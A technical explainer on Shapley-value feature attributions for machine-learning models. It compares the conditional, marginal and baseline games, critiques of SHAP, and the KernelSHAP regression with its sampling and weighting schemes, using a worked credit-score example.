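Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If a patient's feature values are all unique in the data, as is common with continuous measurements, the patient is the only match for any non-empty coalition. Every such coalition then has the value f(x), so the first feature added gets all the credit, and averaging over the orderings gives every feature an equal share. Counting nearby values as matches avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions changed with how close the values had to be. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional game as standard and notes that the distribution it requires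 is typically unknown and has to be approximated. Conditional attributions therefore also depend on a model of the data, which can have its own errors.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the baseline game and support it with a uniqueness theorem about f instead of v. Among methods that compare a case with a reference case, it is the only one that satisfies five conditions, apart from some technical details. Three are additivity (in the slightly stronger form of linearity), symmetry and zero credit for features the model doesn't use. The fourth is that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change the attributions. The fifth is that if the output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's attribution must not fall either. The theorem settles how to construct v from f, but leaves the choice of reference case open. The researchers consider that freedom an advantage.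 For example, a rejected loan applicant can't become younger, so one can choose a reference case of the same age, and age then gets no share of the difference.

The games measure different things, so neither side's objection is decisive. If the aim is to find out which inputs the model uses, a feature it ignores should get zero, and the marginal or baseline game guarantees that. The conditional game is better for describing what we learn about the prediction from knowing each feature. An auditor who suspects that a model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity might want ethnicity to get a non-zero attribution even if the model never receives it, provided she does not take that attribution as proof that the model uses ethnicity directly.

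### The same case in two populations

Choosing a game still leaves the choice of reference data, which can reverse the sign of an attribution. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study people who change their features in response to an explanation, such as drivers who want a lower insurance premium. They consider the model f = x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. The features are independent, so the marginal and conditional games agree. Since the model is also a sum of separate terms, x₂ adds the same amount in every order:

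φ₂ = E[X₂²] − 4² = E[X₂²] − 16.

If x₂ is uniform between 2 and 5 in the reference data, the average of X₂² is 13 and the attribution is −3. If it is uniform between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12. The model and the person are the same in both cases. The slope at x₂ = 4 is −8 in both, so the person can lower the score by raising x₂ slightly.

Both attributions are correct as comparisons. The person's x₂² of 16 subtracts more from the score than usual in one population and less than usual in the other. In the baseline game, the attribution is likewise negative if the reference value is between 0 and 4 and positive if it is above 4. Similarly, a lender could compare an applicant with all past applicants or only with those it approved, and a feature could count for her in one explanation and against her in the other. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret without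 its reference data, and Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for researchers to report such choices.

### The Marques-Silva and Huang critique

The computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang raise a more basic objection that does not depend on correlated features. It starts from the result in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that irrelevant features, which appear in no minimal rule guaranteeing the prediction, can outrank relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

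Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, use a family of models with only two features. One member has these outputs, with all four inputs equally likely:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x₂, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. The expected output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, 1.25 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are. Feature x₁ adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature x₂ adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25, even though it is irrelevant to this prediction.

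Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional games give the same result. The researchers also consider baseline games inadequate, and the table supports this for at least one reference case, (0, 0), where the attributions are 0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the irrelevant feature still ranks first. The problem can also occur without sudden jumps in the output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, construct a continuous model with two real-valued features in which the relevant one again gets 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.5.

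The three researchers do not blame the Shapley value itself. In their diagnosis the fault lies in the value function, which averages the model's outputs, and they propose another:

v(S) = 1 if the values x_S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

A classifier's prediction counts as unchanged if the class stays the same, and a numerical model's prediction counts as unchanged if the output stays within a tolerance that the user sets. In the example above, x₁ alone has value 1 and x₂ alone has value 0, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0. With this value function, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The method also works for classes that have no numerical order, where an average output would be meaningless.

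The new scores contain less information in other respects. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so the credit applicant could not learn from them how many of her 48 points came from income, or whether a feature counted against her. For complex models, checking a guarantee over all possible inputs is too slow, so the researchers' tool, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs, and the guarantee holds only for that sample. If no other input in the sample shares the values x_S, the check succeeds automatically, much as sparse data make conditional values trivial. *The Explanation Game* lets the user count sufficiently close values as equal, which helps but adds another setting to choose.

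Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small data set of iris flowers and 0.70 on another small one, but it was at most 0.21 on six of the others and 0 on one of those six, a set of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too strong for the smaller data sets but fair for most of the larger ones. The comparison doesn't show which ranking is more useful, since the two tools estimate different quantities.

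The researchers call a score misleading when it disagrees with their definition of relevance, so how much the critique matters depends on whether a user cares about guarantees. Many users read a ranking as a list of what decided the prediction, and the examples are convincing evidence against that reading. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that acknowledges the method's limitations but points to its demonstrated effectiveness, its contribution to discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour and that the most significant conclusions based on SHAP should be reassessed. Citations are weak evidence here, and successful discoveries would be better evidence if someone had confirmed them without relying on the attributions.

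### Masking words and image patches

For text and images, absence usually means masking, which replaces part of the input with something meant to be neutral. Lundberg and Lee describe replacing an absent image patch with the average of the neighbouring pixels. Sarpong and Commey list a blurred copy of the image as another possible reference. An entirely black image is also common, but Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the model in the baseline game then runs on mixtures of black and original pixels that look like no real photograph. A black reference also gives zero credit to any patch that is already black, because masking doesn't change it, even if the model recognises an object by its dark shape.

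A classifier that only counts words can mask a word by setting its count to zero. A language model also responds to word order and grammar, so deleting a word may change the structure of the sentence as well. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) use the baseline game with phrases as features and choose the replacements by hand. They explain the output of FinBERT, a language model trained to score the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter scores about 0.94. To make the reference sentence, they delete "strong", replace "earnings" with "financial statement" and change the quarter to the year. This sentence scores about −0.04. The difference of 0.98 is split into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for the phrase about the quarter.

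Chen and Guo also prove that if a word never scores lower than its replacement, whatever the rest of the text, its attribution cannot be negative, because the attribution is an average of marginal contributions and none of them is negative. This is a reasonable check on a method, but it depends on the replacement. Deleting "strong" compares it with a neutral statement, whereas replacing it with "weak" compares good news with bad and would probably give "strong" a larger attribution. Even careful replacements can produce unnatural inputs. Measuring the contribution of "strong" without "earnings" requires scoring "The company reported strong financial statement", which a company would not normally publish.

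## Why does a weighted regression return the Shapley values?

A value function determines the Shapley values. One way to compute them is to average marginal contributions over orders, and another is to fit an additive explanation to the coalition values by weighted least squares. It is not obvious that the fit should return the same values, because it doesn't use orders or marginal contributions.

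Take all the additive explanations that match the game at both ends, so that φ₀ = v(empty coalition) and φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N). Among these, the one that minimises

Σ π(|S|) × [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ]²

has the Shapley values as its coefficients. The outer sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. The weights depend only on a coalition's size s:

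π(s) = (n − 1) / [(n choose s) × s × (n − s)],

where (n choose s) is the number of coalitions of size s. These weights are the Shapley kernel. The word "kernel" just means a weighting here and has nothing to do with the kernel methods of machine learning.

Writing out the factorials gives a simpler form, π(s) = 1/[n × (n−2 choose s−1)]. With four features, the weights are 1/4 for single features, 1/8 for pairs and 1/4 for triples. With 20 features, each single-feature coalition has 48,620 times the weight of each coalition of ten. Although there are far more coalitions of ten, the 20 single-feature coalitions have about five times as much total weight.

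With three features, all the weights are 1/3, so for the credit score we can add up the squared errors without weighting them. The table compares the true values with the sums of the Shapley values 18, 28 and 2.

| Coalition | Value v(S) | Sum of Shapley values | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (income) | 10 | 18 | −8 |
| B (repayment history) | 20 | 28 | −8 |
| C (length of employment) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
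| A and B | 42 | 46 | −4 |
| A and C | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| B and C | 20 | 30 | −10 |

The squared errors add up to 348. This is the best fit in the sense that every other additive explanation dividing the same 48 points has a larger sum. Giving each feature 16 points, for example, raises it to 1,036. The fit is still poor, since it overestimates every coalition in the table.

### Solving the regression

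To keep the formulas short, we assume the empty coalition has value 0 and multiply all the weights by n, which doesn't change where the minimum lies. The weights are then w(s) = 1/(n−2 choose s−1).

At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of credit from one feature to another can't reduce the error. The weighted errors of the coalitions that contain i must therefore have the same sum for every feature i:

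Σ w(|S|) × [v(S) − Σ φⱼ] = λ, over all S that contain i.

These are the normal equations of the regression, and the common number λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint on the total. In the table, the errors of the three coalitions that contain income are −8, −4 and −10, which add up to −22. The sums for repayment history and length of employment are also −22.

Let bᵢ be the weighted sum of v(S) over the coalitions that contain i, leaving out the full set. Let q be the total weight of the coalitions that contain a given feature, and p the total weight of those that contain a given pair. Because the weights depend only on size, q is the same for every feature and p for every pair. The matrix of the regression therefore has only two distinct entries, q on the diagonal and p everywhere else. Since the attributions add up to v(N), the normal equations become

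(q − p) × φᵢ = bᵢ − p × v(N) − λ.

The difference q − p is the total weight of the coalitions that contain i but not j. There are (n−2 choose s−1) of these for each size s, and each has weight 1/(n−2 choose s−1), so every size contributes 1. The sizes run from 1 to n − 1, so q − p = n − 1.

The last two terms of the equation are the same for every feature, and the constraint on the total determines them. If b̄ is the average of the bᵢ, the solution is

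φᵢ = v(N)/n + (bᵢ − b̄)/(n − 1).

Each feature gets an equal share of the total, plus or minus a correction that depends on how valuable the coalitions containing it are. For the credit score, the values of the coalitions that contain income add up to 10 + 42 + 10 = 62. The sums for repayment history and length of employment are 82 and 30, and the average of the three sums is 58. Adding half of each sum's difference from this average to the equal share of 16 gives attributions of 16 + 4/2 = 18 for income, 16 + 24/2 = 28 for repayment history and 16 − 28/2 = 2 for length of employment.

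It remains to check that this agrees with the Shapley formula for any number of features. A coalition's value appears in bⱼ for each of its s members, so it enters b̄ with the factor w(s) × s/n. In φᵢ, the value of a coalition of size s is therefore multiplied by

- w(s) × (n − s)/[n(n − 1)] = (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n! if the coalition contains i
- −w(s) × s/[n(n − 1)] = −s!(n − s − 1)!/n! if it does not.

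These are the factors in the sum over marginal contributions, where each coalition with i has a plus sign and each coalition without i has a minus sign. The full set has the factor 1/n in both formulas.

The minimum is also unique, because the weighted error of any other attributions with the same total exceeds it by n − 1 times the sum of their squared differences from the Shapley values. The equal split of the credit score differs from the Shapley values by 2, 12 and 14 points, so its weighted error of 1,036 exceeds the minimum of 348 by 2 × (4 + 144 + 196) = 688.

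*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) solves the same problem by treating the weights as probabilities of drawing each coalition. Each diagonal entry of the matrix is then the probability that a given feature is in a randomly drawn coalition, which the paper shows is exactly 1/2 for any number of features n. The other entries depend on n but not on the model, so they can be computed without running it.

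### Why these weights?

Most of the derivation would work with other positive weights that depend only on coalition size. The solution would have the same form, with a different value of q − p in place of n − 1. It would still be efficient because of the constraint, symmetric because the weights don't depend on which features are in a coalition, and additive because it is linear in v. However, it would generally lack the null player property.

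Suppose the lender's data also include shoe size, which the model does not use. With four features, the choice of weights starts to matter. If all coalitions count equally, the regression gives income 17.875, repayment history 27.875, length of employment 1.875 and shoe size 0.375. The total is right, but shoe size should get 0. With the Shapley kernel, the regression gives 18, 28, 2 and 0.

For a null feature to get zero in every game, the contributions of v(S with i) and v(S) to its attribution must cancel, since the two values are equal. This requires

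(n − s − 1) × w(s + 1) = s × w(s).

Musco and Witter (2024) use this identity in their own short proof of the result in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. The identity also determines the weights. Once we choose a weight for single features, it gives the weight for pairs, then for triples and so on, and the result is the Shapley kernel up to a common factor. So among weights that depend only on size, only the Shapley kernel and its multiples satisfy the null player property.

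Other weights lead to other rules from game theory. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the attribution as a function of the kernel and compares several kernels. One gives the least-squares prenucleolus, the rule that gave shoe size 0.375 points. Another doubles the weight with each added feature. For the original three-feature credit score, it gives about 18.67, 28.67 and 0.67. The total is still 48, but length of employment gets only a third of its Shapley value.

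Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, prove that every linear rule for dividing a game's value solves some least-squares problem. The proof is easy, because one can always minimise the distance to the rule's own output. A least-squares formulation is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer Shapley values. The case for them still rests on the axioms, and the regression provides a way to compute them for all features at once.

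### Infinite weights at both ends

The formula for the Shapley kernel divides by zero when s = 0 or s = n. Lundberg and Lee treat these two weights as infinite. Any error on the empty or full coalition would then make the total weighted error infinite, so the fit has to match v(empty coalition) and v(N) exactly. They recommend using these two equations to eliminate two of the unknowns before solving. For instance, we can set φ₀ to v(empty coalition) and replace φ_C with 48 − φ_A − φ_B, which leaves an ordinary regression with two coefficients.

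Software can also use a large finite weight. In the credit score example, keep φ₀ at 0, give the six intermediate coalitions a weight of 1 each, and give the full set a weight M. The attributions then add up to

48 − 66/(5 + 3M).

With M = 1, the total is 39.75 and the attributions are 15.25, 25.25 and −0.75. With M = 10, the total is about 46.1, and with M = 10⁶ it falls short of 48 by about 0.00002. The shortfall is always split equally among the three features, so the differences between their attributions are correct even when M is small. *shapr* suggests a constant such as 10⁶ for the two infinite weights.

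Lundberg and Lee argued informally that very large weights have the same effect as constraints. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) proved this formally in *KernelSHAP-IQ*. They write the solution of the unconstrained regression as a weighted sum of the coalition values, let the large weight grow without limit, and check that every coefficient approaches the one in the Shapley formula. This filled a small gap, since the version with exact constraints was already well established. The difference between large weights and exact constraints matters more when the regression includes interactions, because large weights then do not always correspond to constraints that a fit can satisfy.

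### From game theory to LIME

The result is much older than KernelSHAP. Faigle and Grabisch trace it to a 1988 paper by Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau. They solved the constrained regression for all positive weights that depend only on coalition size, and identified the Shapley value as a special case. Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman studied the regression with equal weights and found that its coefficients are the Banzhaf values when there is no constraint on the total.

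Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998) turned these solutions into a family, the least-square values. According to *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (2025), their characterisation of the family includes a condition on games without interactions and a monotonicity axiom. For a game without interactions, the regression fits perfectly and returns what each feature adds. Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo also claimed that the regression has a unique solution for any choice of weights. Faigle and Grabisch correct this claim, because some weights allow no solution or several, so the theorem needs extra conditions. Faigle and Grabisch's paper misprints the Shapley weights as (n−2 choose s−1) instead of its reciprocal. This makes no difference with three features, but with four the misprinted weights would give shoe size 0.75 points.

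*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) brought the regression into machine learning. Lundberg and Lee started from LIME, which minimises a weighted error plus a penalty for complexity, and asked which choices would make its attributions satisfy Young's axioms. They arrived at squared error, no penalty and the Shapley kernel. In a footnote to their better-known 2017 paper, they say that they discovered the parallel with Charnes and colleagues while preparing the manuscript. They added the connection to LIME, and with it the idea of estimating the regression from a sample of coalitions.

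Lundberg and Lee also offer an intuition for the result. The mean of a set of data points is the number that minimises the sum of squared distances to them. A Shapley value is a difference between two weighted means, one over coalitions with the feature and one over coalitions without it, so it is reasonable to look for a regression that returns Shapley values. This intuition does not explain the particular form of the weights, which comes from the null player condition.

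### What LIME's weights return

LIME's regression has no constraint on the total, and its weights fall as more components go missing. Suppose the squared distance from the original case is the number of absent features, as it is for the ordinary distance between lists of zeros and ones. Each absent feature then multiplies the weight by the same factor, exp(−1/σ²). These are the fits to all eight coalitions of the credit score:

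| Weights | Income | Repayment history | Length of employment | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, σ very large | 17.5 | 27.5 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| LIME, weight halves per absent feature (σ ≈ 1.2) | 20.67 | 30.67 | 2.67 | 54 |
| LIME, σ close to zero | 28 | 38 | 6 | 72 |
| Shapley kernel | 18 | 28 | 2 | 48 |

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that LIME's default exponential kernel gives the Banzhaf values when it is very wide and the removal test when it is very narrow. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) similarly obtains the removal test from a kernel that counts only the full set and the coalitions that lack one feature. If the weight halves with each absent feature, the coefficient of income is its average marginal contribution when each other feature is present with probability 2/3. So LIME also averages marginal contributions here, but it gives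 more weight to large coalitions, and σ controls how much more.

The choice of weights also determines how much errors in the coalition values affect the attributions. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* calculates the worst case for several rules, measuring the error in the coalition values and in the attributions by the square root of the sum of squares. The removal test can multiply the error by √(n + 1), and the Shapley value by at most √(2/n). With 20 features, these factors are about 4.6 and 0.32. The Banzhaf value has an even smaller factor. Accuracy under noise is therefore a reason to avoid a very narrow LIME kernel, but not a reason to choose Shapley values over every alternative.

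The choice of kernel can change both the size and the sign of an estimated effect. Lundberg and Lee's 2016 paper compares LIME with the Shapley kernel on two decision trees. On a tree that used only 3 of 100 features, the sizes of the estimated effects changed noticeably, and on one that used all ten of its features, an estimated effect changed sign. Two trees can't show how often this happens, and a reversed sign isn't necessarily a mistake by LIME, which estimates a different quantity.

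LIME also differs in how it chooses samples. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out that LIME for images keeps each patch with probability 1/2, so most samples contain about half of the patches. With 20 patches, about 74% of the samples contain between 8 and 12. The Shapley kernel puts only 14% of its total weight on coalitions of those sizes, and 30% on coalitions that contain exactly one patch or all but one.

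LIME's coefficients can still have a clear meaning. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, the coefficient of a patch resembles the sum of Integrated Gradients over its pixels. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) lists the weights among the key differences between LIME and KernelSHAP, because KernelSHAP's weights are chosen to recover the Shapley values in the limit.

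### A kernel that does not measure closeness

In LIME, the weights reflect a judgement about which altered inputs are close enough to the original to matter. The Shapley kernel can't be read this way because it is symmetric. With 20 features, a coalition that lacks one feature has the same weight as a coalition that lacks 19. If LIME's weight halved with each absent feature, the first would count 262,144 times as much as the second. The Shapley kernel has no distance term or adjustable width, and it is the same for every model and input with the same number of features.

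*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) nevertheless describes LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods, among others, as local approximations of a model that use different neighbourhoods. It defines a neighbourhood as any probability distribution over altered inputs, so the Shapley kernel counts as one. It also proves that if a model is too complex for the type of explanation, then for any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where it is inaccurate. Describing the methods this way is useful for comparing them, but "local" here doesn't mean that the Shapley fit is especially accurate near the original case.

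If the lender hides the applicant's income, the credit score falls to 20 points above the starting point. The Shapley fit predicts 28 + 2 = 30. LIME with a very small σ predicts exactly 20, because it fits only the full set and the coalitions that lack one feature. This narrow fit is better for predicting the effect of hiding one feature, but its coefficients add up to 72, so they cannot serve as a division of the 48 points.

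## How does KernelSHAP work from a sample of coalitions?

KernelSHAP keeps the Shapley-kernel regression and the constraint on the total but uses only a sample of the coalitions. With n features and m draws, it works as follows.

1. Compute v(empty coalition) and v(N). The first value is φ₀, and the difference between the two is the total to divide.
2. Draw a size s between 1 and n − 1 with probability proportional to 1/[s(n − s)], then pick s features at random. Do this m times. The same coalition may come up more than once.
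3. Compute v(S) for every coalition drawn.
4. Weight each draw by π(|S|)/p(S), where p(S) is the probability of drawing S.
5. Find the attributions that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors and add up to the total.

Step 2 draws coalitions with probability proportional to their Shapley-kernel weights, without listing all 2ⁿ coalitions. Step 4 corrects for the sampling, so that the sampled error is on average a constant multiple of the full error. Because p(S) is proportional to π(|S|), every draw gets the same weight, and a coalition drawn three times counts three times. The correction matters for other schemes, such as leverage-score sampling, which draws coalitions according to how much they can influence the fit.

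Covert and Lee give the solution in closed form. Let Â be the n × n matrix whose entry for features i and j is the share of draws that contain both. Let b̂ᵢ be the average of v(S) − v(empty coalition) over all draws, counting a draw as zero if it lacks i. Then

φ̂ = Â⁻¹b̂ + c × Â⁻¹1,

where 1 is a column of ones and the number c makes the attributions add up to the total.

Suppose the lender can evaluate only four coalitions between the empty and the full one, and draws A, B, C and AB. Their values are 10, 20, 0 and 42. Without the constraint, the best fit is 14 for income, 24 for repayment history and 0 for length of employment. These add up to 38, which is 10 points short of 48. The second term of the formula adds 2, 2 and 6 points, so the estimates are 16, 26 and 6. Length of employment gets most of the missing points because it appears in only one of the four coalitions, so changing its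 coefficient increases the squared error less. The exact values are 18, 28 and 2, so the squared errors of the three estimates add up to 4 + 4 + 16 = 24.

With m coalitions and n features, forming the regression matrix takes about mn² operations and solving the equations takes about n³. For 20 features and 2,000 coalitions, both steps together take a fraction of a second. If each coalition value is an average over 100 reference rows, the same explanation needs 200,000 model outputs, which take more than three minutes at a millisecond each. Researchers therefore usually compare estimators by the number of coalition values they need. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, point out that the regression matrix does not depend on the prediction being explained. Someone who explains many predictions with the same coalitions can therefore prepare the matrix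 once, but still has to compute the coalition values for every prediction.

### Comparison with permutation sampling

Permutation sampling needs no regression, because it averages each feature's marginal contributions over randomly drawn orders. Within one order, a coalition's value affects the credits of at most two features, the last to join the coalition and the next to join after it. In the order A, B, C, where the credits are 10, 32 and 6, the value of AB affects the credits of repayment history (B) and length of employment (C), but not that of income (A).

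KernelSHAP estimates all the attributions in one fit, so each sampled coalition's value affects all of them. If v(AB) were 43 in the sample above, the estimates would be 16.2, 26.2 and 5.6 instead of 16, 26 and 6. Olsen and Jullum consider this the main reason KernelSHAP is efficient when coalition values take a lot of computation.

Permutation sampling is unbiased, and each order divides the total exactly. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that if the features fall into groups with no interactions between groups, even a single order gives each group the correct total. KernelSHAP lacks this property. In their example with ten features, KernelSHAP was more accurate per evaluation. Permutation sampling had clearly smaller errors for the same number of samples, but each of its samples was an order together with its reverse, which they count as 20 evaluations, while each KernelSHAP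 sample was a coalition and its complement, which takes two.

### The original estimator and an unbiased one

Covert and Lee could not determine whether KernelSHAP is unbiased, because its formula multiplies b̂ by the inverse of Â, and both depend on the same random draws. They therefore built a second estimator that is easier to analyse, replacing Â with its exact expected value, which depends only on the number of features. The resulting estimate is linear in the sampled values, which makes it unbiased.

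The unbiased version can be much less accurate than the original. From the coalitions A, B, C and AB, it estimates 26.5 for income, 34 for repayment history and −12.5 for length of employment, with a squared error of 318.5. A feature appears in half of the draws on average, but length of employment appears in only one of these four, which is partly why its entry in b̂ is low. The original version corrects for this by using the actual counts in Â, but the unbiased version does not. If a model has no interactions, the original is exact once the sample determines a unique fit, while the unbiased version still has sampling error.

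Covert and Lee compared the original and unbiased versions of KernelSHAP on one prediction from a census data set on income. They ran each estimator 250 times and split its mean squared error into squared bias and variance. Variance made up nearly all the error of both, but the original had much less variance and almost no bias. They found the same pattern with other predictions and two more data sets. In a separate test on 100 predictions from each of four data sets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same mean squared error. They recommend the original, and the evidence for that is strong. In the credit score example, the estimates from the 15 possible sets of four different coalitions average exactly 18, 28 and 2, so in one sense they have no bias.

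Mayer and Wüthrich later showed that the original estimator is not unbiased, because the draws may include so few distinct coalitions that the regression has no unique solution, and an estimator that is sometimes undefined cannot be unbiased. This technicality does not establish how large the bias is when a solution exists. More usefully, they showed that for large m the estimator's errors are approximately normal, with a variance proportional to 1/m, a rate that Covert and Lee had only observed in experiments. In a test with four features and 1,000 repetitions at each sample size, the predicted standard deviations were already close to the observed ones at 256 draws.

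### Knowing when to stop

The 1/m rate lets a user attach error bars to an explanation. For the unbiased version, the user can compute the variance directly from the spread of the sampled terms. For the original, Covert and Lee suggest running the regression separately on small batches as the draws accumulate. For example, if the estimates from batches of 100 draws have a variance of 4, the estimate from all 10,000 draws should have a variance of about 4 × 100/10,000 = 0.04. This adds almost no computation because the batches reuse values that the main estimate already needs.

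One stopping rule ends sampling when the largest standard deviation of the estimated attributions, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest attributions, falls below a threshold such as 0.01. In the credit score example, the gap is 28 − 2 = 26 points, so every feature's standard deviation would have to fall below 0.26 points. Because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, the ratio can also be used to forecast how many draws are needed. If it is 0.03 after 1,000 draws, reaching 0.01 should take about 9,000 draws in total. In tests on three types of explanation, these forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate as sampling continued.

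The rule covers only the error from sampling coalitions, so a narrow error bar does not show that the reference data were suitable. Small attributions can still be uncertain relative to their size. A feature worth 0.2 points could easily have the wrong sign when the lender stops sampling.

### Enumerating coalitions and fixing the weights

The SHAP library, the most widely used implementation, includes all of the smallest and largest coalitions when the budget allows, because they have the highest weights and are few in number. It starts with sizes 1 and n − 1 and works inwards, then samples from the remaining sizes. Olsen and Jullum describe the rule for ten features and a budget of 100. A particular single-feature coalition has a probability of 0.0196 per draw, so it appears on average once in about 51 draws. The budget exceeds this threshold, so the library includes all 20 coalitions of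 sizes 1 and 9. The remaining 80 evaluations are below the corresponding threshold of about 248 for sizes 2 and 8, so the library samples from sizes 2 to 8. With a budget of 268, it would have included sizes 2 and 8 in full, and in the researchers' tests the error dropped noticeably at that point.

KernelSHAP gives the fully enumerated coalitions their exact Shapley-kernel weights. It divides the remaining weight among the sampled coalitions in proportion to how often each was drawn. This adds noise, because two coalitions of the same size should have equal weight, but one may be drawn three times and the other once.

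Olsen and Jullum replace the counts with their expected values. If a coalition has probability p per draw, its expected count after L draws is Lp. Among coalitions that came up at least once, the expected count is higher:

Lp / [1 − (1 − p)ᴸ].

The denominator is the probability that the coalition is drawn at least once. With ten features and 100 draws, each draw is 70 times as likely to pick a particular single-feature coalition as a particular coalition of five. Once both are in the sample, though, their expected counts are only about 2.3 and 1.0. Plain Shapley-kernel weights would give the single-feature coalition 70 times the weight, ignoring that the sampled coalitions of five must also represent the many that were not drawn. The researchers found that plain weights performed poorly unless the sample included nearly every coalition.

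The new weights were tested on a boosted-tree model with 10 features, a linear model with 20 and a wine-quality model with 11. All methods used the same precomputed coalition values, so differences in accuracy came only from the choice and weighting of coalitions. Combined with the library's enumeration and consistent pairing of complements, the new weights needed 5 to 50% fewer evaluations than the library for the same mean absolute error, depending on the budget and on how strongly the features were correlated. The tests used conditional Shapley values, but the method does not depend on how v is defined, so it applies equally to the marginal game. It also requires no extra model runs.

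### Paired sampling

Evaluating the complement of every sampled coalition as well gives a larger gain. Covert and Lee introduced this paired sampling for KernelSHAP in 2021. On their four data sets, the original estimator needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples without pairing as with it, and about nine times as many on average.

Suppose the lender spends the four evaluations on two pairs, A with BC and B with AC:

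| Estimate from four coalitions | Income | Repayment history | Length of employment | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, AB | 16 | 26 | 6 | 24 |
| A with BC, B with AC | 19 | 29 | 0 | 6 |
| Exact Shapley values | 18 | 28 | 2 | 0 |

The sample A, B, C, AB was fairly lucky. Sampling any two of the three possible pairs gives a squared error of 6. The other 12 sets of four coalitions give errors between about 15 and 162, averaging 64.

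The Shapley formula explains why complements are useful. In the formula for φᵢ, the values of a coalition that contains i and of its complement have the same factor with opposite signs, so the formula becomes

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)!(n − |S|)!/n!] × [v(S) − v(N without S)],

where S runs over all coalitions that contain i. For income, this is 48/3 + (10 − 20)/3 + (42 − 0)/6 + (10 − 20)/6 = 18. The Shapley values depend only on the differences between complements. If we add 30 points to both v(A) and v(BC), no Shapley value changes. But the estimates from A, B, C and AB change from 16, 26 and 6 to 34, 14 and 0, because the sample includes A without BC. The paired estimates stay at 19, 29 and 0.

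With pairs, the regression also takes a simpler form. Because the attributions have to add up to the total, fitting S and its complement amounts to fitting the sum of the attributions in S to a single target,

[v(S) + v(N) − v(N without S)]/2,

if v(empty coalition) is 0. For income alone, the target is (10 + 48 − 20)/2 = 19, the average of the 10 points it adds when it comes first and the 28 it adds when it comes last.

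### Pairwise interactions at no extra cost

These targets are exact if no interaction involves more than two features. If an interaction between two features is worth 12 points, the Shapley value assigns 6 to each, and the target includes the points assigned to the features in S. When both features are in S, the interaction is part of v(S) and v(N), and the target includes all 12 points. When only one is in S, the interaction is part of v(N) alone, and the target includes 6. When neither is in S, the interaction is part of v(N) and of the complement's value, so the two contributions cancel and the target includes none of the points.

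The credit score fails this condition only because 6 of its points require all three features. When S contains one of the three, the target includes half of these points, but the feature's Shapley share is a third, so the estimates for income and repayment history are each one point too high. Without these 6 points, the full set would be worth 42 and the Shapley values would be 16, 26 and 0. The two pairs would then give exactly these values, whereas the coalitions A, B, C and AB would give 14.8, 24.8 and 2.4.

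Mayer and Wüthrich prove that, for any number of features n, paired KernelSHAP is exact if the game has no interactions above order two and the sample determines a unique solution. As few as n − 1 suitable coalitions and their complements are enough. With 20 features, 38 evaluations plus the values of the empty and full coalitions can replace more than a million evaluations. Permutation sampling is also exact for these games with a single feature order and its reverse, which the SHAP documentation had stated without proof.

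They also propose a test that concludes a game has no interactions above order two if every suitable choice of coalitions gives the same paired estimates. This converse of their result is false. A counterexample is a four-feature game in which coalitions with an odd number of features are worth 2 and all others are worth 0. Every coalition has the same value as its complement, so the paired estimates are always zero, which matches the true Shapley values. Yet the game has a four-way interaction of −16.

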